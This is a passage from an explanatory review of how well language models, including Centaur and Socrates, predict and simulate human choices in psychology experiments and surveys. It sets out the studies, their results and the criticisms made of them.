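The results support part of Park's argument, since training a model to give correct answers seems to make it worse at predicting people who give wrong ones. But they compare each assistant with its own base model, so they don't show that a researcher should choose an open base model over a frontier assistant. Size also affects how well a model predicts people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested Qwen3 base models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 and found that a tenfold increase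 in size lowered the negative log-likelihood by 0.118. A frontier chat model could therefore lose some accuracy in post-training and still predict people better than any base model that researchers can download.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the base models behind their assistants. If the pattern in open models holds for theirs, these base models may simulate people's behaviour in experiments better than the assistants do. The companies could also post-train a model to predict people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, which was post-trained this way, does better than its base model even on new experiments (see the section on Centaur).

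### Age, nationality and diagnoses made no difference

Psych-201 also includes personal details about many participants, so Binz and colleagues could test whether these details improve predictions. Before each transcript, they put a short interview about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

This changed almost nothing. The effect ranged from $d$ = −0.02 (very slightly worse) to 0.02 (very slightly better). The result was the same for base models and assistants, and also in experiments on how behaviour develops with age, where knowing that a participant is eight years old should help.

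The null result is weaker evidence against personas than it seems, because the models were also given the participant's earlier choices. Once a model has 50 of someone's decisions, adding their age may barely improve its predictions. Personal details could still help predict the first few responses, but those responses hardly affect an average over a long session. Digital twins and synthetic respondents usually have to answer without a record of earlier choices. Park and colleagues' simulations had no such record, but even two-hour interviews barely improved their predictions of choices in economic games.

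A person's behaviour in one experiment can help predict their behaviour in another, if the two are similar. Asano and colleagues had 601 people each complete six tasks of two kinds. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Psych-101, then trained it on pairs of these tasks to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in the other. To check whether the model was using information about the individual, they replaced the person's earlier choices with someone else's. The table shows the negative log-likelihood for people the model hadn't trained on.

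| Task to predict | Similar task, own choices | Similar task, someone else's | Different kind of task, own choices | Different kind of task, someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Sorting and estimating | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.094 | 1.130 | 1.120 | 1.125 |

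Asano and colleagues conclude that their model learns tendencies that carry over between different kinds of task. It predicts better than a model without the extra training, but the last two columns suggest that very little of the improvement comes from information about the individual. When the earlier task was of a different kind, a stranger's choices were almost as useful as the person's own. How someone handles risk in one gamble helps predict what they will do in the next, but it helps little in predicting how they will share money.

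## Human error: what larger models still fail to reproduce

Larger models predict people better on average, but size may make no difference on some tasks. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They tested only base models, so differences in post-training could not affect the results. More computing power improved most predictions of opinions and behaviour, but it improved them much less in some experiments on how people take risks and on the shortcuts they use to learn.

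### From computing power to accuracy

The study covers three kinds of prediction:

- **Opinions:** how narrowly defined groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey.
- **Behaviour:** what people chose in experiments from Psych-101.
- **Change over time:** how someone answered a question in 2019, given their earlier answers. The data come from Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that has followed the same people since 1986.

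Ziems and colleagues predict future accuracy in two steps. They first tested 85 small models with the same design and training text but different sizes and training budgets. As the computing power used in training ($C$) increased, the models' loss ($L$) fell steadily:

$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha$$

The loss for behaviour is the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, and the loss for opinions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. Computing power explained 97% of the variation in loss for behaviour, 88% for change over time and 85% for opinions.

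These small models are too weak to show how a lower loss affects accuracy. The second step therefore uses 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to fit a line or an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy.

In one experiment, for example, people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts and learn from the results (a "bandit" task). The best model predicted 72% of choices, with a loss of 0.7. According to the fitted line, 90% accuracy would require a loss of 0.2, and the trend from the small models suggests that this would take about 40 times more computing power. But the forecast assumes that people are predictable enough for 90% accuracy to be possible, which may not be true if they occasionally try an option just to see what it pays.

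### Slow progress on forecasts and distant countries

Forecasts of people's later answers improve much more slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computing power. Their fitted line levels off at 77% accuracy.

For opinions, the results depended on the country. Scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the differences between models in how well they predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The likely reason is that the training text covers some countries much more than others. In a sample of a billion tokens, Ziems and colleagues found 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar.

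They conclude that predictions for under-represented populations will improve more slowly. Their results for Myanmar are less clear, because the small models improved steadily there too. Extending that trend, they estimate that 83 times more computing power would reduce the lowest divergence for Myanmar from 0.48 to about zero. Accuracy for Myanmar is only weakly linked to benchmark scores, so a generally capable model may still predict people there badly, but more training could help.

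The estimate of an 83-fold increase is optimistic, though. Under the formula above, loss never reaches zero, and if the reported slope (−0.25) is the exponent $\beta$, that increase would leave a divergence of about 0.16. Some questions also have only 30 answers from a group, so even a perfect simulator would have a divergence of about 0.05 on a question with four options.

### Risky choices and learning shortcuts

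Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone in at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments. The table shows how well computing power predicted loss, and how well loss predicted accuracy, in five of the experiments. A value of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no relationship.

| Experiment | Computing power and loss ($r^2$) | Loss and accuracy ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with unrelated payouts | 0.97 | 0.61 |
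| Bandit with related payouts | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Choices between gambles, first dataset | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Choices between gambles, second dataset | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Learning several tasks without forgetting | 0.82 | 0.08 |

In the bandit with related payouts, the result from one option gives a clue to the payouts of others. People use such clues in their own ways, and more computing power did not help the small models predict how. But among the 35 larger models, those with better benchmark scores predicted behaviour in this experiment better ($r^2$ = 0.36), so the failure may be limited to small models.

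The evidence on risk is also mixed. People tend to avoid risk even when a gamble is worth more on average than the safe option. Scale helped little with the first set of gambles but moderately with the second.

A model can have a low value in the last column even if it has learned something. As in the tram example, better probabilities lower the loss, but accuracy stays the same if the most likely answer doesn't change.

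Ziems and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 to test whether the larger ones only needed examples of human behaviour. In four of the five experiments where scale had helped least, the largest fine-tuned model was not significantly better than the smallest. It was significantly better in the fifth, and in two other experiments chosen because scale had helped there.

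They conclude that model size alone is not enough to reproduce some human shortcuts. The smallest fine-tuned model may also have already learned most of what is predictable. Earlier researchers captured people's choices in the second set of gambles with simple machine-learning models, which suggests that examples of human choices matter more than model size for this task.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

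A game shows why a model that is good at solving problems can be bad at predicting people. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on. After $n$ steps the guess is

$$50 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

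Continuing forever leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own guess.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this version with four groups of 15 to 18 people and offered a prize of about $13. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22.

A simulator that gave the game's solution, 0, for every player would have a Wasserstein distance of 36.7 from these players, over a third of the scale. Its average would be much further from theirs than that of a simulator that ignored the two-thirds rule and predicted 50. Answering 0 would also have been a poor way to win, because the winning target was about 24.5 and a strong player has to judge how far other people will reason.

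The right prediction also depends on who is playing. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared three contests in British, Spanish and German publications. About 7,900 readers entered, with one or two weeks to think. The averages were lower, at 18.9, 25.5 and 22.1. The most popular guesses were around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium, so a simulator needs to reproduce a mixture of people who stop reasoning at different points. The section on BehaviorBench compares frontier models' guesses with human ones.

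*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) describes this as the difference between a solver, which puts all its probability on the best response, and a sampler, which has to reproduce the spread of human behaviour. Making a solver more random does not make it a good sampler, because random variation around 0 would not produce clusters of guesses at 33 and 22.

### The assumption that people are rational

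Chat models made a similar mistake when predicting which gambles other people would choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used 9,831 problems from the second set of gambles in the table above. They compared the models' predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12, for instance, has an expected value of $6.

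When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would choose the higher-value gamble in about 97% of problems, but people favoured it in about 74%. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher-value gamble, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.48.

A model of people as rational predicted their choices better than GPT-4o did when it answered immediately. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what people had chosen.

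People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged what someone's choices between bags of sweets revealed about their tastes, and its judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A simulated person can therefore seem realistic to human readers and still make choices that real people would not make.

Newer models follow expected value even more closely when they choose for themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives the percentage of trials in which models took a gamble over a sure option:

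| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |

The four newer models usually avoided the gamble when both options had equal value, which looks like risk aversion. However, people often give up expected value to avoid risk, and GPT-5.2 almost never did. These results describe the models' own choices, and a model that chooses this way could still predict people well.

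Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. One explanation is that questions about beliefs more often have a correct answer. The result for preferences and the weak effect of scale on predicting gambles can both hold, because the two studies measured different things. A model can give typical human answers about preferences without being able to predict which gambles people will accept.

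A model can also reproduce a human bias for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model more likely to choose the premium one, as it does for people. According to the economic theory they were testing, this happens because people buying a treat care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A simulator like this might correctly predict that shoppers choose more expensive jam in a luxurious shop, but fail to predict what happens when the price goes up.

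Reasoning did not reliably make the models less sensitive to these descriptions, and sometimes made them more sensitive. No people answered these questions, so the comparison with humans relies on a theory and earlier research.

### Correct answers and uniform mistakes

Models fail to reproduce human error in at least two ways, which need different remedies. One is that they give the correct answer when asked to imitate someone who gets it wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested this by asking models to play students with a particular misconception. Several models began with reasoning that fitted the misconception but abandoned it during the conversation, and feedback aimed at the misconception had barely more effect than unrelated feedback. A reasoning version of Qwen3 changed its answers more often than the ordinary version, but was worse at distinguishing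 relevant feedback from irrelevant feedback when doing so.

The other failure is reproducing a bias too consistently. In supply chains, small changes in customer demand tend to cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain, partly because people think only about the short term. Simulated managers in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also produced this "bullwhip effect", but their decisions were more stable than people's. *Rationality Check!* (2025) similarly found that groups of models were more alike, and more inclined to cooperate, than groups of people.

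In framing experiments, people often prefer a certain outcome when the wording presents the options as gains, and a gamble when it presents the same options as losses. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, the simulated participants often chose the certain outcome under both wordings.

Suppose 70% of people choose the certain outcome when the options are described as gains and 40% when they are described as losses, with equal numbers of people seeing each wording. The table compares three simulators that have no information about individuals.

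| Simulator | Certain outcome, gains | Certain outcome, losses | Framing effect | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the certain outcome | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 55% |
| Gives everyone the bias | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 65% |
| Draws answers with the human odds | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |

The second simulator predicts individuals best but produces an effect more than three times too large. The first misses the effect completely but predicts individuals as accurately as the third.

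As with survey answers, asking for percentages could help with the second simulator's mistake, but it would not help a model that expects everyone to choose correctly. Telling models to predict a human didn't help in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games either, so correcting that expectation probably requires training on people's actual choices.

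## Centaur: a model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is the best-known model trained on people's actual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues released it with a preprint, *Centaur* (2024), and published their full results in Nature in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They reported that it predicts participants' next choices better than the model they built it from, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Critics have since shown that much of this advantage depends on seeing a participant's earlier choices. Centaur is less convincing when it plays through an experiment by itself.

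### Training a small set of added weights

The training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. For example, people choose repeatedly between slot machines, pick gambles, remember letters or learn which cards predict rain. As in Psych-201, each record is the text of one participant's whole session.

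Binz and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and left its existing parameters, also called weights, unchanged. To each layer they added small "adapters", and trained only those. If $X$ is the input to part of a layer and $W$ is the original table of weights, the new output is

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the trained tables and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. The saving comes from their shape. A table $W$ with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. Binz and colleagues made $L_1$ only eight columns wide and $L_2$ only eight rows high, so for a $W$ of that size the two would hold 128,000 numbers between them. Over the whole model, the added weights came to 0.15% of the original number, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

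Training gave Centaur the full text of Psych-101 but adjusted its weights only according to how well it predicted the human responses. The dataset has about 254 million tokens, so if a typical choice takes one token, choices make up only around 4% of the text. Training on every token would have mostly taught Centaur to predict the experimenters' instructions and feedback.

Binz and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, reason or play roles. None predicted people's behaviour better than the base model, so Centaur's improvement doesn't come from fine-tuning in general.

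### New participants, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models. A cognitive model is usually a few equations for how people do one kind of task. For slot machines, a common one is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which keeps an estimate $V$ of what each machine pays and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

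Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The model then gives machine $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta V_i}$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Suppose both estimates start at 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 2.5. After one machine pays out 1, its estimate rises to 0.75, and the model predicts a 65% chance that the person will choose that machine next.

The table shows the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

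| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Changed cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each choice the participants made a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.

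The second test used the "two-step task", in which a first choice affects which options come next. Psych-101 includes a version about spaceships looking for treasure, and the test used magic carpets instead. The third used a gambling task with three options, which Psych-101 includes only in a two-option version. The fourth used logic problems based on the American law school admission test, because Psych-101 has no logical reasoning experiments. Centaur still predicted answers better than Llama on these problems, but its score is equivalent to giving each answer a probability of only 19%.

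The comparison is a little unfair to the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, but psychologists usually fit such models to each person, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out. Centaur can adjust to an individual as it reads the session, while a cognitive model with fixed parameters can only update its estimates of the options. In the third test, the cognitive model also had to use parameters from the two-option task. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. Neither problem affects the comparison with Llama, which read the same transcripts as Centaur.

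Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six kinds of experiment that were not in Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted better than Llama in all six, but the difference in one of them, a task with long sequences of decisions, could easily have been chance (p = 0.14).

Training on human mistakes did not make Centaur worse at giving correct answers. It matched Llama on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and did better on one that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. So a model can get better at predicting people without losing general ability, at least when training changes it as little as it changed Centaur.

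In 2026, the Psych-201 study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Centaur further on new tasks that it hadn't been trained on. Its predictions improved by an average of $d$ = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.48, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Post-training made the assistants in that study worse at predicting people, so its effect seems to depend on whether it trains a model to match people's actual responses or to respond as a good assistant should.

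Many of the experiments that Psych-201 added are new versions of slot-machine and two-step tasks, which Psych-101 already covered. So the result is good evidence that Centaur's training carries over to new experiments, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

### Removing the instructions

If Centaur has learned how people respond to a task, it should need to know what the task is. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

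- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw and did.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text said.

Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks without the instructions or with the misleading ones. With only the sequence of choices, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't really understand the instructions. But it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so its predictions depended partly on the task text.

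The test with the letter J is less damaging than it looks. Liu and Ding measured the probability Centaur gave to what participants had done, right or wrong. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* incorrectly reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers after an instruction to choose option A. The participants were never told to press J, and the transcript showed them pressing other keys. Given that transcript, a good simulator should stop predicting J.

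The test with only the choices is stronger evidence. On two tasks, Centaur made better predictions from only the keys someone had pressed than the cognitive models did with the details of the task. Centaur can therefore beat a cognitive model without using any of the information that the experiment was designed to study. People do repeat themselves, alternate and form habits, so using these patterns is still a legitimate way to predict their choices.

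In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also took away the earlier choices, and found that Centaur then did worse than cognitive models on some tasks.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication, but the Nature paper contains a relevant test. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model should be able to reach given how inconsistent people's choices are. Centaur beat the ceiling because the estimate treats each choice as separate, while Centaur could use the earlier ones. When Centaur had to predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the ceiling.

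This answers the strongest version of the criticism, since a model that had learned only patterns in sequences would have had no earlier choices to predict from. But it also supports Xie and Zhu's main point, because in these two experiments Centaur lost its lead over the cognitive models when the earlier choices were removed. Centaur's low score on SimBench, where models also see no earlier choices, is consistent with this.

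### Playing through a whole session

In all the main tests, Centaur's input includes each real choice before it predicts the next one, so its mistakes can't build up. A researcher trying out a new experiment has no human choices to supply, so Centaur has to generate the whole session, and each choice it generates becomes part of the input for the next.

Success at the first task doesn't guarantee success at the second. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The machine they start with pays well for 50 rounds and then badly, and they switch to the other one for good in round 55. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if the rule plays the game itself, it never switches.

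A small error in a model's predicted probabilities can greatly change the behaviour it simulates. Suppose people repeat their last choice 95% of the time. A model that predicts 99% has a negative log-likelihood of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a model that predicts 95%. But when each model generates its own sequence of choices, the first makes the same choice about 100 times in a row on average, and the second about 20 times.

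Binz and colleagues did run Centaur this way in three tasks. In the "horizon task", people choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. With six, it makes sense to use some early choices to learn about the less familiar machine. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded and others mixed the two, as human players do.

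The third task was to predict other players' moves in economic games. Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time and about artificial players 35% of the time. The original participants also predicted human players more accurately. Live Science gave "up to 64%" as Centaur's accuracy across psychological experiments, but the paper reports that figure only for this task.

Namazova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from three tasks of their own:

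| Task | Predicting the next choice | Playing the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines that swap payouts halfway | Better than Llama | Weak and erratic switching, less realistic than Llama's |
| Horizon task | About as good as a cognitive model | No sign that more remaining choices led to more exploration |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | Worse than a cognitive model | Far more errors than people |

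In the first task, some of Centaur's simulated players chose the same machine until the end, and others seemed to choose at random. However, Namazova and colleagues compared these players with data generated by the Rescorla–Wagner model, not with people. They also used the assistant version of Llama. The result shows that a model can make good predictions without playing realistically, but it is weaker evidence of how far Centaur is from human players.

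The horizon task result is a bigger problem for Centaur, because Centaur had trained on that task and was compared with real participants. The result also appears to contradict the Nature paper. Both results could be right if Centaur explores about as much as people overall but fails to explore more when it has more choices left. That would still be a serious failure, since researchers designed the task to measure this difference. A simple mistake in using the model seems unlikely, because Namazova and colleagues used the original prompts and thank Binz for advice on evaluating it.

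The cognitive model may have made better predictions than Centaur on the card-sorting task because it was fitted to other participants in the same experiment, while Centaur had not trained on the task. That difference doesn't explain Centaur's errors when it did the task itself. It often kept using a rule after feedback that the rule was wrong, or dropped one that was working.

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find which experimental designs produce the largest effects and to estimate how many participants a study needs. Both uses require Centaur to simulate whole sessions realistically. Its high scores for predicting the next choice don't show that it can do this, and the evidence from free simulation is mixed even on tasks it was trained on.

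### Remembering 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has ordinary human limits. Science (2025) reported their results in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. The researchers also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could achieve.

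Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits, so Centaur was trained on how people do with lists of ordinary length. It apparently didn't learn that they would fail on a much longer list. A language model can look back at everything in its text, and nothing in its design makes it forget. When Centaur predicts a real participant's answers, that person's earlier answers show how good their memory is, which may hide the problem.

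Liu and Ding, at Zhejiang, object that Centaur doesn't follow an absurd instruction, whereas Bowers and his Bristol colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that absurd instructions make it behave implausibly. A simulator should be judged in both cases by what a person would do. A person would probably press J every time if told to, but couldn't respond within a millisecond.

The published Nature paper doesn't address the digit test. Its evidence that Centaur generalises comes from tasks that real people had completed, so it doesn't show how Centaur responds to tasks beyond human ability. Centaur's failure on the digit test matters less for anyone running experiments similar to ordinary ones.

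### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Bowers and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it, and that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough to know which psychological effects it reproduces. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and a similar model could probably learn any data with regular patterns.

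Binz and colleagues found one sign of a deeper similarity between Centaur and people. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. But it best predicted activity in the part of the brain that controls the right hand, which participants used to respond. As the researchers acknowledge, this may just reflect how well Centaur predicts participants' choices.

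In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no significant difference, and also matched the brain scans well. The researchers conclude that neither kind of match shows that a model works like a mind. Their result also suggests that, on some tasks, good information about the task can replace much of the training on human choices.

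None of this matters much to someone who only wants predictions. Namazova and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of Centaur, point out that AlphaFold is extremely useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

The Nature paper also claims less than some of its critics suggest. It describes turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and gives an example of how this might work. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. From the data, DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this proposal into equations and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the equations didn't. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the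 majority.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5, on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters (lower is better). A psychologist can read and test the resulting short equation. But the researchers seem to have used the same participants to find the exceptions and to score the new equation, and nobody has yet shown that the method works beyond this one small task.

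## Socrates: a model trained on social science survey experiments

Unlike Centaur, which learned mostly from abstract tasks such as choosing between slot machines, Socrates learned from survey experiments. In these, researchers randomly show people different texts or images and then ask everyone the same questions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that Socrates matched the spread of answers in new studies better than GPT-4o. The version that matched the spread best was worse than GPT-4o at predicting individuals' answers. Two of the paper's four authors, Park and Bernstein, co-founded Simile.

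### Turning 210 studies into one dataset

The data come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs peer-reviewed experiments on representative samples of Americans. A typical study has about 1,900 participants. The data are public, but each study has its own files and codebook. Kolluri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini-high to read each study's documents, identify the conditions and questions, and write a program that turned the data into text. If the program failed, the agent tried again.

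The researchers found 443 public projects, which left 321 studies after they removed duplicates, and the agent converted 210 of these. It skipped studies if it couldn't find what each group had seen, or if the answers weren't yes/no or on a scale. For many others, it failed to write working code. The resulting dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people, or about seven each, and covers 1,194 conditions and 1,197 questions.

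Each record contains a demographic profile, what the person saw, a question and the person's answer. In one record, a somewhat liberal 29-year-old woman reads about Emily, the daughter of factory workers, whose university will pay the costs her family can't. The woman then rates from 1 to 6 how likely she would be to recommend studying history.

The agent counted a conversion as successful if its program ran without errors and produced some output for each row. Neither check would detect answers attached to the wrong experimental condition. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately avoided manual corrections, so the dataset may contain such errors. These would do little harm to a model learning how people answer a question overall, but more to one learning how a treatment changes their answers.

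### Imitating an answer or preferring it

Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two small open assistants, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, in three ways:

- **Imitation** trains the model to give a high probability to the recorded answer. If 60% of similar people say yes, the model gets the lowest average penalty by predicting 60%, so it learns the spread of answers.
- **Imitation with reasoning** adds a short explanation before each answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote these explanations after seeing what the person had answered.
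- **Preference training** shows the model two answers to the same question in the same condition, one from the person described and a different one from someone else. The model learns to favour the person's own answer.

The preference method is called direct preference optimisation. If $F$ gives the model's probabilities before training and $F'$ its probabilities now, the loss for a person's own answer $r^+$ and the other answer $r^-$ is

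$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{F'(r^+)}{F(r^+)} - \beta \log\frac{F'(r^-)}{F(r^-)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of one answer relative to the other. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to match the share of people who give each answer, so this method should improve individual predictions more than predicted distributions.

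### Results on new studies

Kolluri and colleagues trained Socrates on 170 studies and tested it on the other 40. They scored accuracy the same way as for the Columbia twins, with credit for near misses, and put the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, with five example answers | 73.2% | 0.161 |
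| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned, reasoning first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen, imitation | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen, imitation with reasoning | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| Qwen, preference training | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2% | 0.203 |

Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate people's answers reduced the distance between its predicted spread of answers and the real one by 26%, and put it 13% ahead of GPT-4o. Both figures come from comparisons with weak baselines. Without fine-tuning, Qwen matched the spread no better than a uniform guess, and asking that same model to reason before answering achieved most of the improvement. GPT-4o did better when its prompt included five people's answers to a similar question, which cut Socrates's lead to 6%.

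Imitation lowered accuracy because it made the predictions more varied, the same trade-off as in the tram example. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.192 for people's answers, 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama's and 0.154 for GPT-4o's. Guesses near the middle of a scale are rarely far wrong, and in 30% of the test studies, always guessing the middle was more accurate than drawing answers from the real distribution. Preference training gave the best accuracy, but it was only about one point better than GPT-4o.

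Kolluri and colleagues also conclude that Socrates comes close to the real distributions, because resampling the human answers gave a distance of 0.125. That figure looks much too high. The dataset has about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question. On an evenly split yes/no question, resampling that many answers would give a distance of about 0.02, and you would expect 0.125 only with about ten answers. The test probably used far fewer answers per comparison than the dataset contains. If so, random noise raised every model's distance, and 0.125 is a poor measure of how much room there is to improve.

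### New conditions, questions and participants

The gains were much larger when the model had trained on other parts of the same study. Kolluri and colleagues ran two further tests, holding out a quarter of the conditions in one and a quarter of the outcome questions in the other. The table gives Llama's Wasserstein distances.

| What was new | Not fine-tuned | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning |
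|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| The question | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| The condition | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.063 |

The best result for new conditions is a 71% improvement, compared with 30% for new studies. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models predict well how a treatment changes answers but predict badly what the answers would be without it. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on people's answers to a question in three conditions can repeat those answers for the fourth, and will be nearly right if the treatments have small effects. Comparing Socrates with a rule that copies the answers from another condition would show whether the model had learned anything about the treatments.

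For new participants in familiar studies, preference training on 10% of the participants raised accuracy from 71% to 75%. Training on more participants improved accuracy only slightly further, which Kolluri and colleagues attribute to the small size of their models.

### Gaps between demographic groups

Kolluri and colleagues also found that training Llama by imitation reduced the Wasserstein distance by 28.5% on average across demographic categories. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell by only 10.6%, so predictions improved for almost every group but didn't become much more equal.

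The gap between income groups grew from 0.123 to 0.157. The distance fell by 70% for people with household incomes below $5,000, whom Llama already predicted best, but by only 23% for people earning $150,000 to $175,000. The gains were also small for some political groups, such as strong Democrats (12%) and people leaning Democratic (9%).

### SubPOP: training on the results of polls

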